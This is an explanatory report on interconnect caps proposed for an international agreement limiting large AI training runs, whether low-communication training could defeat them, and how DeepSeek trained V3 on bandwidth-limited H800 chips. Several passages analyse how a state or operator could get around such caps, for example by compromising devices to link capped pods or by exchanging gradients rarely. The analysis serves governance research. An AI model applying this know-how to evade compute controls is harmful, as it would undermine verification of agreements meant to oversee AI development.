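# Can low-communication training defeat interconnect limits on AI chips?

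## What an interconnect cap is and what it is meant to prevent

An interconnect cap is a limit on how fast AI chips can exchange data over the links between them, which are called the interconnect. AI chips are specialized processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that train and run AI models. AI governance researchers have proposed such caps for a possible international agreement to restrict the training of very large models. Under a cap, chips could still run existing models for users, but thousands of them could not work together to train a new one. The proposal relies on the fact that ordinary training moves enormous amounts of data between chips, but engineers have spent several years finding ways to train while moving much less.

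No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of one. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would also require the owners of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a data-center chip Nvidia introduced in 2022) to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

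A ban like that would leave companies with many chips they had bought for training but could no longer use for it. They could destroy the chips, store them, or keep using them with some capability removed. The draft allows for all three. It counts a surplus or broken chip as a working one until the agreement's technical body certifies its destruction. Owners must switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing. The technical body may also restrict the data rate and the delay between chips to distinguish permitted inference (running a finished model) from prohibited training. An earlier scheme, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), likewise confines AI chips to a short list of sites that includes data centers, storage facilities and "elimination facilities".

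The case for destroying the chips is about breakout, a country's dash to build the forbidden system before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues concede that the dash could be quick if the chips still exist, while rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries had decommissioned both the chips and the factories. They keep the chips anyway, because people would otherwise lose the use of today's AI systems and because they doubt that a harsher plan is politically viable. A cap is a compromise between the two positions, but it is closer to keeping the chips, because a country that openly leaves the agreement can rewire its data centers in far less than a decade. A cap can make secret cheating slow while the agreement is in force.

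### Why limit the links

A regulator who wants to weaken a chip for training but not for inference has few good options. Slowing the arithmetic hurts both. Slowing the chip's access to its own memory probably hurts inference more, since generating text requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) from memory. Slowing the links between chips should hurt training more, because training uses far more chips than inference. Frontier companies train on very large clusters, in some cases of more than 100,000 H100s, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Inference needs roughly as many chips as it takes to hold the model in memory.

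Holding a large model in memory takes about ten chips. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which fill 810 GB at 2 bytes each. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a standard server with eight of them holds 640 GB, and the model needs two servers. Larger groups of chips run a model more efficiently, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the most detailed treatment of interconnect caps, suggests allowing groups of perhaps 128.

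Inference and training also differ in what data has to enter and leave a group. During inference, only text does, as tokens (words or pieces of words), and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. In the most common way of joining many groups for training, each group works on its own share of the data and then exchanges a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. A link that is fast enough for tokens can therefore be far too slow for gradients.

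Scher and Thiergart want a cap to make large training so slow that nobody would bother, but they do not claim it would make such training impossible. They give a slowdown by a factor of 100 as an example, which would turn a three-month run into one that takes 25 years.

Even a perfect cap cannot prevent small training runs, though, because the chips inside one group can always train by themselves. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using low-precision arithmetic at half their peak speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 128 H100s would need about three months, and in nine months they could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. So a cap that allows groups of 128 chips cannot by itself enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. It could hold back runs ten or a hundred times larger, but for anything smaller inspectors would need smaller groups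 or some other check.

### Chips, networks and units

Data centers usually house AI chips in servers of eight. A very fast connection called the scale-up link joins the chips within a server. Nvidia's version, NVLink, spans a whole rack of 72 chips in newer products. A slower scale-out network, generally built with InfiniBand or Ethernet equipment, joins the servers into a cluster. The data center's connections to other sites and to the internet are slower still per chip.

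Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link can carry per second. Network engineers count it in bits (b), while chip designers tend to count it in bytes (B), and 1 byte is 8 bits. Nvidia also adds the two directions of NVLink together, so the 900 GB/s it advertises for the H100 is 450 GB/s out of the chip and 450 GB/s in. A network port rated at 400 Gb/s carries that much each way, which is 50 GB/s. NVLink is therefore nine times as fast as the network port, although the quoted figures of 900 and 400 make it look only about twice as fast. The table gives bandwidth in one direction only.

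| Link | Each way, in bits | Each way, in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, one H100 chip | 3,600 Gb/s | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink, one H800 chip | 1,600 Gb/s | 200 GB/s |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet port serving one chip in a large cluster | 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s |
| Ordinary Ethernet cable | 1 Gb/s | 125 MB/s |
| Example of a limit around a group of chips | 1 Mb/s | 125 KB/s |

Latency is the delay before the first bit of a message arrives. The time to deliver a message is roughly the latency plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth. Ignoring latency, a 1 GB (8 Gb) message takes 0.02 seconds at 400 Gb/s and 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, at 1 Mb/s. The latency of a transatlantic cable, some tens of milliseconds, would more than double the first time but barely change the second. Bandwidth therefore matters far more for large, infrequent messages. Latency matters when chips must exchange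 many small messages and wait for each one, as they do when they split the work of a single model layer.

### Chip-level and pod-level caps

Proposals and existing rules limit two quite different things under the name of interconnect.

A chip-level cap limits the data rate of each chip's links. The standard example is the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. Nvidia introduced it after *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricted sales of the company's faster chips. Nvidia cut the combined NVLink rate in both directions from 900 to 400 GB/s. It left the ports to the scale-out network at full speed, and owners could connect as many H800s as they liked.

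A pod-level cap limits the data rate between a group of chips, called a pod, and everything outside it, while links inside the pod stay fast. In Scher and Thiergart's example, chips within a pod exchange data at more than 400 Gb/s, while the pod's connection to the outside runs at about 1 Mb/s, a reduction by a factor of 400,000. The H800's reduction was a factor of 2.25. Because the reductions differ so much, evidence about one cap may be of very little use in judging the other.

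The pod-level cap in their example would come from special network equipment with a physical switch that allows either the very low rate or the normal one. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm the switch's position without seeing the model, its training data or any code, which makes the approach attractive when the parties are rival governments. Owners could fit the equipment to chips already in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a related method, which would put taps on the line between a data center's clusters and the outside world and record the traffic for later checking. The taps would monitor traffic at a higher level than the pod, and would not by themselves slow the exchange of data between pods in the same building.

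### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The pod-level cap goes back at least to a 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, who called it a "fixed set". The manufacturer would assemble a predefined group of chips with high bandwidth between them and severely limited bandwidth to anything outside the group. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the design, each chip is authorized to connect only to the others in its pod. A root of trust (a protected component whose results the rest of the system can rely on) verifies the connections. The chips check for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they find one.

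A fixed set is a pod-level cap, even though the mechanism is in the chips. Whether a cap is chip-level or pod-level depends on which traffic it limits, not on which hardware enforces it.

A fixed set is harder to undo than a switch in a network cabinet because the manufacturer builds the limit in. It is also harder to operate, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a pod that accepts only its original chips has no obvious way to take a replacement. It also doesn't protect existing chips unless someone can retrofit them. Its effectiveness depends largely on how well the hardware resists tampering by a state that owns it and has years to work on it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security for governance mechanisms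 on chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss an adjustable cap that does not use a predefined group of chips. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. Each chip may communicate with only a limited number of others, and only a trusted body such as a regulator can raise that limit. The chips look up the limit periodically and reduce or close their connections if the regulator has lowered it. An operator with permission for a larger project could get a higher limit without buying new hardware. O'Gara and colleagues also mention a variant that limits the total bandwidth between chips.

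Whether an interconnect cap limits the size of a training run depends on which connections it counts. In one standard procedure for combining gradients, the chips form a ring and each passes data only to its neighbors, so even a limit of two direct contacts per chip would allow a ring of any length. To bound the size of a run, the cap would have to count everything that a chip can reach through others, but a single chip or network switch can detect only the devices next to it. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One remedy they consider is for chips to encrypt all outgoing traffic, so that whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can form a cluster. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the server's main processor, but would probably need more for NVLink.

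In both designs, an attacker could connect officially separate pods by compromising only a few devices. Groups that train on separate shares of the data need only the averaged gradient from one another, and the compromised devices could carry these averages between pods.

### The objection from low-communication training

A pod-level cap keeps chips out of large training runs only if training across a slow link is impractical, which is true of current methods but may not remain so. If engineers can reorganize training so that pods exchange little data, an attacker could use capped chips for large training runs without breaking the cap. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralized training, which combines distant or weakly connected groups of chips, to become a larger challenge as it improves, and they think it would weaken limits on clusters more than licensing or location checks. Scher and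 Thiergart accounted for some such methods when they chose 1 Mb/s for their example, but they describe the adjustment as rough and a large source of error.

DeepSeek's experience is relevant to the chip-level cap. The company trained V3, a model near the frontier of its time, on H800s, which raises the question of how much the reduced NVLink rate held it back. But its servers had a full-speed scale-out network, so its experience doesn't show what would have happened under a pod-level cap. The evidence on pod-level caps comes mainly from DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before it exchanges anything with the others. DiLoCo doesn't reduce the traffic inside a group, so it offers little help when chips have slow links to their immediate neighbors.

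## How much data ordinary training has to move

Companies train a language model by repeating a training step about a million times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter so the model predicts that text better, and apply the changes. The amount of data the chips have to exchange depends on how engineers divide this work among them, and some divisions require over a hundred times more traffic than others.

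### One training step

A training step begins with the forward pass. Each layer of the model takes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, and computes a new list for the next layer. The length of this list is the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The last layer predicts the next token, and the chips compare the prediction with the real text to measure the error. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer back to the first to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The chips then update the parameters using an optimizer, a rule that converts gradients into parameter changes.

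Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) explains that every multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more of the same size in the backward pass. A step therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports batches of about 16 million tokens on 16,384 H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion FLOP per second. Each such batch needs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which takes the cluster 6.2 seconds.

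Developers train on many chips for memory as well as speed. With the popular Adam optimizer, training needs about 10 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would fill the memory of more than 50 H100s, not counting activations.

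### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers can split training across chips by giving them different data, different slices of a layer, different layers, or different specialist parts of a layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only four ways. DiLoCo and gradient compression, for example, modify the first, which is called data parallelism.

**Data parallelism** trains several copies of the model, called replicas, on different shares of the batch. The replicas exchange nothing during the forward pass. In the backward pass, each computes its own gradient, and they average these before updating their parameters. To average efficiently, they cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are replicas and pass partial sums around until each replica holds the finished total for one piece. Then they pass the finished pieces around until every replica has them all. In each step,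 a replica receives almost two numbers per parameter. This volume grows with the number of parameters but doesn't depend on how much text the replica has processed.

**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within each layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's output, so the chips have to combine their results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, before they can continue. They send activations, so the volume grows with the number of tokens, the width of the model and the number of layers. When many chips share a layer, engineers can split the matrices by both rows and columns, and total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of chips. The exchanges are so frequent that engineers normally keep tensor parallelism on scale-up links such as NVLink.

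**Pipeline parallelism** splits the model's layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and puts each stage on a different chip. Each stage sends only its final activations to the next stage and receives a gradient of the same size back. This traffic grows with the number of tokens and the model's width, but not with the number of layers in a stage. Chips sit idle while later stages wait for the first data and earlier stages wait for gradients to return. Engineers reduce this idle time, called the bubble, by splitting the batch into microbatches and sending them through one after another. With P stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves chips idle for a fraction (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. Each Llama replica had 16 stages and 16 sequences of text per step, so with one sequence per microbatch that schedule would leave chips idle 48% of the time. Meta instead gave each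 chip several non-adjacent groups of layers, which shortens the bubble but increases traffic in proportion to the number of groups. Newer schedules can remove the bubble almost entirely by postponing some of the backward pass, but they need more memory.

**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks called experts. A router picks an expert for each token, and the chips send the token's activations to wherever that expert is stored. This can happen at every layer, so the volume of data grows with the number of tokens, the model's width and the number of layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume one expert per token, and models that use several send more. DeepSeek trained V3 with expert parallelism but without tensor parallelism.

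The table gives their formulas for the total traffic in a cluster during one step, measured by how many numbers are received. N is the number of parameters, b the number of tokens in the batch, d the width and L the number of layers. R, T, P and E are the numbers of replicas, slices per layer, pipeline stages and expert groups. The last column applies the formulas to Llama 3.1 405B, assuming 2 bytes per number and the simplest pipeline schedule.

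| Form | What the chips send | Usual link | Numbers per step | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, once per step | Scale-out network | 2N(R − 1) | about 210 TB |
| Tensor parallelism (few slices) | Activations, in every layer | Scale-up link | 4bdL(T − 1) | about 1,900 TB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations, at each stage boundary | Scale-out network | 2bd(P − 1) | about 16 TB |
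| Expert parallelism | Activations, in every layer | Scale-up link and scale-out network | 2bd(L − 1)(E − 1)/E | not used |

Large runs combine several forms of parallelism. The number of chips is the product of the number of divisions in each form, but the traffic from each form grows no faster than its own number of divisions. Increasing several moderately therefore produces less traffic than increasing one enormously. Meta cut each layer into 8 slices, one for each chip in a server (tensor parallelism), and spread 16 pipeline stages over 16 servers. Those 128 chips held one replica, and the cluster had 128 replicas. Data parallelism used the most distant connections because it tolerates delay best. Tensor parallelism produced by far the most traffic, but all of it stayed inside the servers, so a pod-level cap would not affect it.

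### The gap between gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart use one of Llama's 128-chip replicas as their example of a pod. In each step, the pod has to send its gradient and receive an averaged gradient of the same size. At 2 bytes per number, each is as large as the model (810 GB). A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 GB/s (about 1 Tb/s) in each direction.

Scher and Thiergart estimate the bandwidth inference needs from Meta's measurement that 16 H100s can read about 5,000 tokens of prompt per second. At that rate, 128 would read 40,000, which at 17 bits per token comes to 680 Kb/s, or 85 KB/s. Generating text is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, so 128 would need only 17 KB/s. As a check, they calculate how quickly a pod processed text during Llama's training, and get 45 KB/s.

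Sending the gradients takes about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as sending the tokens, and a pod-level cap set a little above 85 KB/s relies on this gap.

The estimate for gradients is lower than what Meta sent. Scher and Thiergart assume that a central server averages the gradients, so each pod sends its gradient once and receives the average once. When the replicas average among themselves, each sends and receives nearly twice as much. Meta also used 4 bytes per gradient to avoid rounding errors. If its chips then shared the updated parameters at 2 bytes each, a pod would have exchanged about 6 bytes per parameter each way, or three times the 810 GB. But someone trying to evade a cap would copy the method that sends the least data rather than Meta's, and might use far fewer than 2 bytes per parameter.

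The token estimate could be too high or too low. Software can probably compress text to less than one bit per token, which would widen the gap. But 128 chips working together may handle more than eight times as many tokens as 16, which Scher and Thiergart call a major source of error. The calculation also covers only text, and a pod that generates images or video would need much more bandwidth. Even if the token estimate were ten times too low, the gap would still be a factor of 150,000.

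A more important assumption is that the pods exchange gradients after every 131,072 tokens, each pod's share of a Llama batch. Suppose a pod sustains F FLOP per second and processes t tokens between exchanges. Processing those tokens takes 6Nt/F seconds, and the pod then has 2N bytes to send, so it needs a bandwidth of F/(3t) bytes per second. The model's size, N, cancels out because a larger model has more gradients to send but also takes longer to process each token. For a pod of a given speed, the required bandwidth depends only on how much text it processes between exchanges. If eight pods instead of 128 shared Llama's batch, each would process 16 times as much text per step and need only about 8 GB/s, though the whole run would take 16 times as long.

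An attacker with many pods could try to get the same saving from a larger batch. This works up to a point called the critical batch size. A gradient computed from a batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is precise enough, extra text in the same step adds little, and the computation is better spent on another step. DiLoCo avoids this limit because its pods take many separate steps between exchanges.

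The gap is also much narrower if the pods use pipeline parallelism. Llama's activations take about 33 KB per token at a stage boundary, while the token itself takes about 2 bytes. This ratio of roughly 15,000 is a hundred times smaller than the ratio for gradients, so a cap designed only against data parallelism could be too loose.

### Why sending less matters mainly on slow links

Ordinary training runs on fast links, where engineers gain almost nothing by sending less data. The amount they send is therefore a poor guide to how little they could send.

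One reason is that chips can send data while they compute, so a step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two rather than their sum. This overlap suits data parallelism well because the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, and chips can send those while they work on the earlier layers. In tensor parallelism, the next calculation usually needs the data being sent, so the chips have to wait.

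Each chip in Llama's cluster had a 50 GB/s connection to the network, so a pod of 128 had 6,400 GB/s in each direction. At full speed, the pod could send its 810 GB in 0.13 seconds of a 6.2-second step. Google's chips also have spare network capacity. How To Scale Your Model calculates that pods of Google's TPU v5p chips, with 6.25 GB/s per chip between pods, can complete the exchange entirely during computation if each pod processes at least 71,000 tokens per step. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the pod, because each additional chip adds network capacity. Under a pod-level cap, a larger pod needs more tokens per step to do the same, because its additional chips add no capacity.

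When chips cannot compute and communicate at the same time, Amdahl's law gives the time saved by sending less data. If communication takes up a fraction p of the training time and becomes s times faster, the total time falls to (1 − p) + p/s of what it was. Where communication takes 10% of the time, reducing the traffic a hundredfold shortens the run by just under 10%, and eliminating it would shorten the run by 10%.

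Now suppose the same pod has a connection of only 1 Mb/s. Sending its gradients once takes 75 days, against 6.2 seconds of computing. Communication takes up nearly all of the run, so cutting traffic a hundredfold makes training almost a hundred times faster, at 18 hours per step. Cutting traffic by a factor of 10,000 brings the wait down to 11 minutes. That is still about a hundred times slower than the original cluster, but a cap would have made a technique with almost no commercial value extremely valuable. The developers of frontier models have had little reason to look for such savings inside a data center, which should not reassure the signatories of an agreement.

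### Limits on very large runs

Even with fast links, moving data eventually limits the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this limit theoretically for a three-month run. Larger runs need more chips to finish in that time, so each chip gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Shrinking the pieces reduces the arithmetic faster than it reduces the data, so the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from their own memory or the network. For ordinary dense models on H100s, they estimate that efficiency begins to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The figure for the older A100 is slightly higher, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100.

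Up to a point, companies can pass this limit by paying for more chips and using them less efficiently. But a harder limit, the "latency wall", comes from the steps that chips have to take in sequence. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, so a run with N parameters and batches of b tokens takes 20N/b steps. In their simplified model each step passes through at least 4L matrix multiplications, one after another. If each of those takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share the work, the largest possible model has

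N = (training time × b) / (80 × L × 9 microseconds).

With batches of 4 million tokens and about 100 layers, this gives roughly 400 trillion parameters and a training run of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Even unlimited bandwidth would not help, because the delay would remain.

Both results depend heavily on how quickly batches can grow as models do. The permitted computation increases with the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the uncertainty at one or two orders of magnitude even before considering other assumptions about growth. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plain-language account of the work, includes a revision based on a study by Zhang and colleagues. That study, published a few days before the paper, found that useful batch sizes grow faster than the paper had assumed. With the faster growth, efficiency starts to fall at about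 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than a hundred times the paper's threshold.

None of these limits would help enforce an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is 20,000 times lower than even the original estimate of where efficiency starts to fall. Latency would also do little to stop pods from training together across a slow link. If the pods use only data parallelism between them, they incur the network's delay about twice per step, and a delay of a tenth of a second would add little to a step that lasts several seconds. The agreement would therefore have to rely almost entirely on the bandwidth limit.

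## How DeepSeek-V3 was trained on H800 chips

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published V3 at the end of 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that, by the company's own measurements, performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes the model and the training software, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the hardware influenced both.

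### The cluster

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s in 256 servers, with eight chips in each. The H800's reduced NVLink carries 200 GB/s each way, compared with 450 GB/s on the H100. In practice, Zhao and colleagues could use about 160 GB/s of the H800's 200. Nvidia had also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which is used in scientific simulation but is hardly needed for language-model training.

Each server had eight uncapped InfiniBand adapters, one per chip. Each adapter can carry 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s) each way, but Zhao and colleagues assume only 40 GB/s is usable because latency and small messages use up some of the capacity. An H800 could therefore exchange data about four times as fast with chips in its own server as with chips in other servers.

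Zhao and colleagues present the eight adapters as compensation for the slow NVLink. But Meta's H100s also had one 400 Gb/s port each when Meta trained Llama 3.1, so DeepSeek's scale-out network was normal for a large cluster. In an early reaction, *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, The Next Platform guessed that DeepSeek had only 100 Gb/s adapters, which would have made the achievement much harder to explain.

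DeepSeek later released its communication software as a library, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), along with speed tests run on H800s with V3's training settings. The software reached 153 to 158 GB/s inside a server and 43 to 58 GB/s between servers. A 50 GB/s port cannot carry 58 GB/s, so the higher figures probably include data that never left its server. They also reflect later improvements by engineers at Tencent, who made the software up to 30% faster.

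The InfiniBand network was split into eight separate networks. The first chip in every server connected to one of them, the second chip to another, and so on. Over InfiniBand, a chip could directly reach only the chips in the same position in other servers, so data for a chip in a different position also had to pass over NVLink. This layout needs fewer switches than a single large network. It could have supported 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues say "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

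### How DeepSeek divided the model

V3 has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, with a width of 7,168. Each layer after the first three has 256 experts, from which the router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. As a result, each token uses only 37 billion of the parameters.

DeepSeek split the layers into 16 pipeline stages of 128 chips each. Within each stage, it spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts from each layer on every chip. Each stage therefore had two such 64-chip groups, and the whole cluster held two replicas of 1,024 chips each.

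This division produces a lot of traffic between servers, because every token goes out to its experts and back in each of 58 layers, in both the forward and backward passes. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation. If the chips had waited for each exchange to finish, they would have been idle about half the time.

### No tensor parallelism

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. It did use tensor parallelism to run the finished model.

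Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a rough estimate of how much communication tensor parallelism would have required. If DeepSeek had cut every layer of V3 into eight slices, each chip would have received about 750 GB per training step. At 160 GB/s, that would have taken 4.7 seconds, while the whole step took 20 seconds. An H100 that could use the same share of its NVLink rate would have needed 2.1 seconds. These are upper estimates, because engineers could have chosen to slice only the part of each layer outside the experts. But chips usually have to wait for this kind of traffic, so most of the difference between the H800 and the H100 would have lengthened the step.

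Avoiding tensor parallelism created a memory problem, because each chip had to hold every non-expert part of its stage in full. To save memory, DeepSeek's engineers discarded some intermediate results that took little computation and recalculated them in the backward pass. They stored many activations in 1 byte per number and the optimizer's running averages in 2 bytes, but kept the main copy of the parameters and the gradients at 4 bytes. They also moved a smoothed copy of the model, used to track progress, into the servers' ordinary memory.

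### DualPipe

DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for pipeline parallelism, pairs two microbatches on the same chip so that the chip computes on one while the network carries data for the other.

The pairs arise naturally in a pipeline. *Introducing Piper* (University of Washington, 2026), which presents software for designing training schedules, gives an example with two stages and two microbatches, here called A and B. If each pass takes one turn, the schedule runs as follows.

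| Turn | Chips with the first half of the model | Chips with the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A forward | idle |
| 2 | B forward | A forward |
| 3 | idle | B forward and A backward, together |
| 4 | A backward | B backward |
| 5 | B backward | idle |

In turn 3, the chips with the second half have finished A's forward pass and can begin its backward pass, just as B arrives for its forward pass. For one layer, B's forward pass consists of attention (which relates each token to the ones before it), sending the tokens to the experts, the experts' computation, and returning the results. A's backward pass goes through these steps in reverse. B's pass therefore starts with computation and A's with communication, so the chips can compute for one while communicating for the other.

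| Slot | The chip computes | The network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attention for B | A's gradients to the experts |
| 2 | the experts' backward pass for A | B's tokens to the experts |
| 3 | the experts' forward pass for B | A's gradients back from the experts |
| 4 | attention's backward pass for A | B's results back from the experts |

One after the other, the two passes would take eight slots. Together they take four, and the chip is never idle.

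A backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so real slots differ in length. DeepSeek therefore split the backward computation into two parts. One computes the gradients that earlier layers need. The other computes the corrections to the layer's own parameters, which aren't needed until the end of the step, so the chip can do this part whenever there is a gap. The engineers also adjusted by hand how much of each chip worked on communication.

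With only two microbatches, the schedule produces a single pair of passes. DeepSeek used many more microbatches and fed them in from both ends of the pipeline at once. Zhao and colleagues measured a full training step at 19.9 seconds. The chips spent 14.0 seconds on paired passes and 3.6 seconds on unpaired ones, which occurred mostly while the pipeline filled and emptied. They were idle for 2.1 seconds, about 10% of the step, and spent 0.3 seconds updating the parameters.

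DualPipe's main contribution was hiding the expert traffic. It also shortens idle time, but an earlier schedule already provided most of that improvement. Suppose a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and half of it can be postponed. With 16 stages, the formulas in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* give idle time equal to 45 forward passes for a common older schedule and 15 for a newer one that, like DualPipe, postpones part of the backward pass. DualPipe's idle time equals 14 forward passes if pairing forward and backward passes saves no time, and less if it does.

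Because DualPipe feeds microbatches from both ends of the pipeline, each chip must hold two stages of the model, and the cluster stores twice as many copies of every parameter. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, showed that this duplication was unnecessary. The two halves of the pipeline mirror each other, so engineers can keep one half and fold the schedule into a V shape, in which each chip holds one early stage and one late stage. This version has the same idle time but doubles the traffic between stages, though that traffic is small compared with the expert traffic. DeepSeek later adopted it as DualPipeV. Qi and colleagues also found that some of DualPipe's idle time exists only because forward and backward passes have to stay paired. Without expert parallelism, they could rearrange the schedule to remove the idle time completely.

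Overlapping communication with computation can at most double training speed if the two take equally long. The Next Platform speculated about a larger effect, in which chips that had been idle 75% of the time would do the work of four times as many. DeepSeek's measured ratio of computation to communication does not support an effect that large.

### Routing each token to at most four servers

Overlap works only if communication takes no longer than the computation it overlaps with, so DeepSeek also had to reduce the traffic. Otherwise, a token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would cross the InfiniBand network eight times. Zhao and colleagues give the time for this as 8t, where t is the time to send one token.

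The first way they reduced InfiniBand traffic was to send each token only once to any server. The token travels over InfiniBand to the chip in the destination server that has the same position as the sending chip. That chip then passes it over NVLink to the chips that hold the chosen experts. This reduces the InfiniBand time per token to Mt, where M is the number of servers that hold at least one of the token's experts. If the router picked experts at random, M would average about 5.3.

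DeepSeek then limited M to four. The router scores every expert for each token. For each of the eight servers, it adds up the two highest scores among that server's 32 experts, then keeps the four servers with the highest totals. It then picks the eight highest-scoring experts within those four servers. Some tokens miss an expert they would otherwise have used, which could make the model slightly worse. DeepSeek tested this limit on smaller models before the full run, as it did with its other changes for speed.

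When experts return their results, the process runs in reverse. Chips in the same server add up their results for a token and send only the total over the InfiniBand network.

This arrangement suited the H800 because it moved work from the slower InfiniBand network to NVLink, and it still left some NVLink capacity unused. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 160 GB/s for NVLink and the full 50 GB/s for an InfiniBand port, a ratio of 3.2, so NVLink can pass on about three copies of a token in the time a port takes to receive one. V3 needed an average of two copies per server when a token's eight experts were spread across four servers. DeepSeek calculated that it could have used 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. The bottleneck for expert traffic between servers was therefore the uncapped InfiniBand port.

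The chips also have to wait if the router sends too many tokens to the same experts. To balance the load, DeepSeek added a small adjustment to each expert's score when routing tokens. After every step, the software lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. This kept the load even enough that DeepSeek never had to drop a token.

### Sending tokens in one byte per number

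Most companies at the time trained in BF16, a format that takes 2 bytes per number. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplication in FP8, which takes 1 byte, and also sent tokens to the experts in FP8.

A format this small can represent only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large activation can ruin the precision of the others. To solve this, DeepSeek divided each token's activations into groups of 128 numbers and gave each group its own scale. In tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the error on the training text stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 result.

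DeepSeek still sent the experts' results back in BF16, because the model was more sensitive to errors in them. A round trip therefore took 3 bytes per number instead of 4, or 25% less. Zhao and colleagues also tried a logarithmic format for the return trip. With 10 bits per number it was about as accurate as BF16, but they did not use it because converting to and from the format could have added 50 to 100% overhead to communication.

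One can calculate from the model's dimensions how much these measures saved in total. The table shows the data that crosses the InfiniBand network for one token in one layer's forward pass. The last column gives the time each port would need at 40 GB/s to transfer its data for a full step of 63 million tokens, including the backward pass.

| Arrangement | To the experts | Back from the experts | Port time per step |
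|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate copies in BF16 | 115 KB | 115 KB | 20.4 s |
| One copy to each of four servers, in BF16 | 57 KB | 57 KB | 10.2 s |
| The same, with FP8 on the way out | 29 KB | 57 KB | 7.7 s |

Without the savings, the ports would have needed slightly longer than the whole 19.9-second step, even running continuously. The last row looks better than DeepSeek's computation-to-communication ratio of about 1:1, probably partly because the calculation ignores latency, uneven loads and the extra trip over NVLink.

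FP8 also made it harder, in one respect, to overlap communication with computation. The H800 can in theory multiply matrices twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and faster arithmetic leaves less time to transfer data while the chips are computing.

### Processing units for communication

An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its arithmetic. DeepSeek reserved up to 20 of them, or 15%, for communication during training. These units passed tokens between InfiniBand and NVLink, copied data in and out of the chip's network buffers, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. Their matrix-multiplication circuits were almost entirely unused. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for these tasks.

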